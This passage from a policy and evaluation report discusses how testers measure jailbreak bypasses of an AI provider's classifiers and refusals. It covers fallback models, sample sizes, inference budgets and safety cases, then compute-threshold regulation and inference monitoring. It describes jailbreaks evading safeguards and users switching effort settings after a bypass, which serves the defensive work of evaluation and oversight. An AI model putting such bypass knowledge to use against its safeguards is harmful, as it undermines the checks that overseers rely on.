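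These products cover the classifier but not the model's own refusals. Zhu and colleagues counted every exchange that the classifier didn't block as an evasion, so a refusal from the model would also have counted. The second step therefore separates the outcomes. Zhu and colleagues also found that versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier didn't reduce capability more, so a tester can't assume a trade-off between evasion and capability.

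After a fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so a tester who continues the conversation could measure the wrong model. Each attempt should start a new conversation, and the log should show which model answered. Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, already lets testers set the fallback models and records the category of a refusal.

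Testers also need large samples. If none of 25 independent attempts bypasses the safeguards, the true chance of a bypass could still be as high as 11% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Ruling out a chance above 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so testers also need many different requests.

AISI recommends plotting an agent's performance against budget instead of reporting a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score at that budget is only a lower bound. In AISI's shorter hacking exercises, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget for each test by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks.

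A large company can afford such tests. Testing five jailbreaks at three effort levels, with ten runs each, would take 150 runs. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs $85, so 150 runs of that size would cost about $12,750. Testing every combination of effort, context length and budget would cost far more, so evaluators will probably have to start with cheap runs and then concentrate on the settings that look most dangerous. AISI is also working on ways to predict high-budget performance from cheaper runs.

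### What a safety case has to cover

A safety case needs to cover every setting customers can use and changes between settings. Suppose a provider decides that a useful yield above 5% is unacceptable. The invented model in the table passes at each fixed effort level but fails if users can switch from the lowest to the highest after a bypass. The provider could prevent the switch, strengthen the safeguards at low effort, or have the classifier check the conversation again when the setting changes.

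The case also goes out of date when the service changes. Within about three months of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had changed its biology classifier, its fallback models and its charges for blocked requests. Each of these changes could alter what an attacker gets or pays. Developers should probably repeat at least the most worrying tests after such a change, even if the model's weights stay the same.

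Outsiders have trouble checking these arguments because much of the evidence is private. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged it "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break the cybersecurity safeguards. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic's later assessment of chemical and biological risk for relying largely on subjective evidence and disclosing no independent evaluation. It calls for an outside assessor with access to all the non-public data. Curves showing bypass and capability at each setting would give such an assessor concrete results to reproduce.

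### Rules based on training compute

Several governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10^26, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure along with a revenue test.

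Users' control over inference compute weakens the link between a model's training compute and what it can do. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27. The gain is very uncertain. Ord estimates that each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to 3 to 10 times more training compute, so the model in his example would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 operations. The lower end is below the American threshold, and performance may level off before inference compute rises that much.

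Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1 as a real example. Its training took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the European threshold, but it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Some of that performance came from training the model to reason, so inference compute doesn't account for all of it.

Ord nevertheless thinks regulators shouldn't necessarily abandon the thresholds. The most capable models will probably still be those with a lot of training compute, and they also benefit from extra inference. A threshold gives companies and regulators a clear line that exempts most small developers. The jailbreak results also support a threshold, since stronger Claude models kept more of their ability under attack. A regulator who can examine only a few models could sensibly start with the largest.

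Ansari's claim that the European, American and British rules don't address inference is true of their thresholds. But Ord notes that the code of practice for the European law requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute. A model above the threshold should therefore be tested with realistic amounts of reasoning. A smaller model may not be tested this way, even if a customer could make it just as capable at a few dangerous tasks.

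Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of inference compute. This would catch more of the relevant models but make the cutoff less clear. Regulators could also rely on tests of dangerous capabilities at large inference budgets. According to Ord, the European law already lets officials designate a model based on its capabilities, but California's SB 53 doesn't.

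Caparelli Piochi's rules, which are still only proposals, would require providers to declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call and to test dangerous capabilities at that budget. The declared figure would be of little use for estimating an agent's total reasoning over hundreds of calls, and testing only at the maximum would miss refusals that weaken at low effort. Regulators could fix both problems by asking for test results at several settings and the total budget for a whole task.

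Rules on how people use models may be harder to enforce than to write. Ansari examined 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting inference, and found that major providers already had the commercial technology for 15 of them. These ratings are partly a matter of judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Ord also expects identity checks to become less effective as more companies supply inference compute, because customers rejected by one company can go to another.
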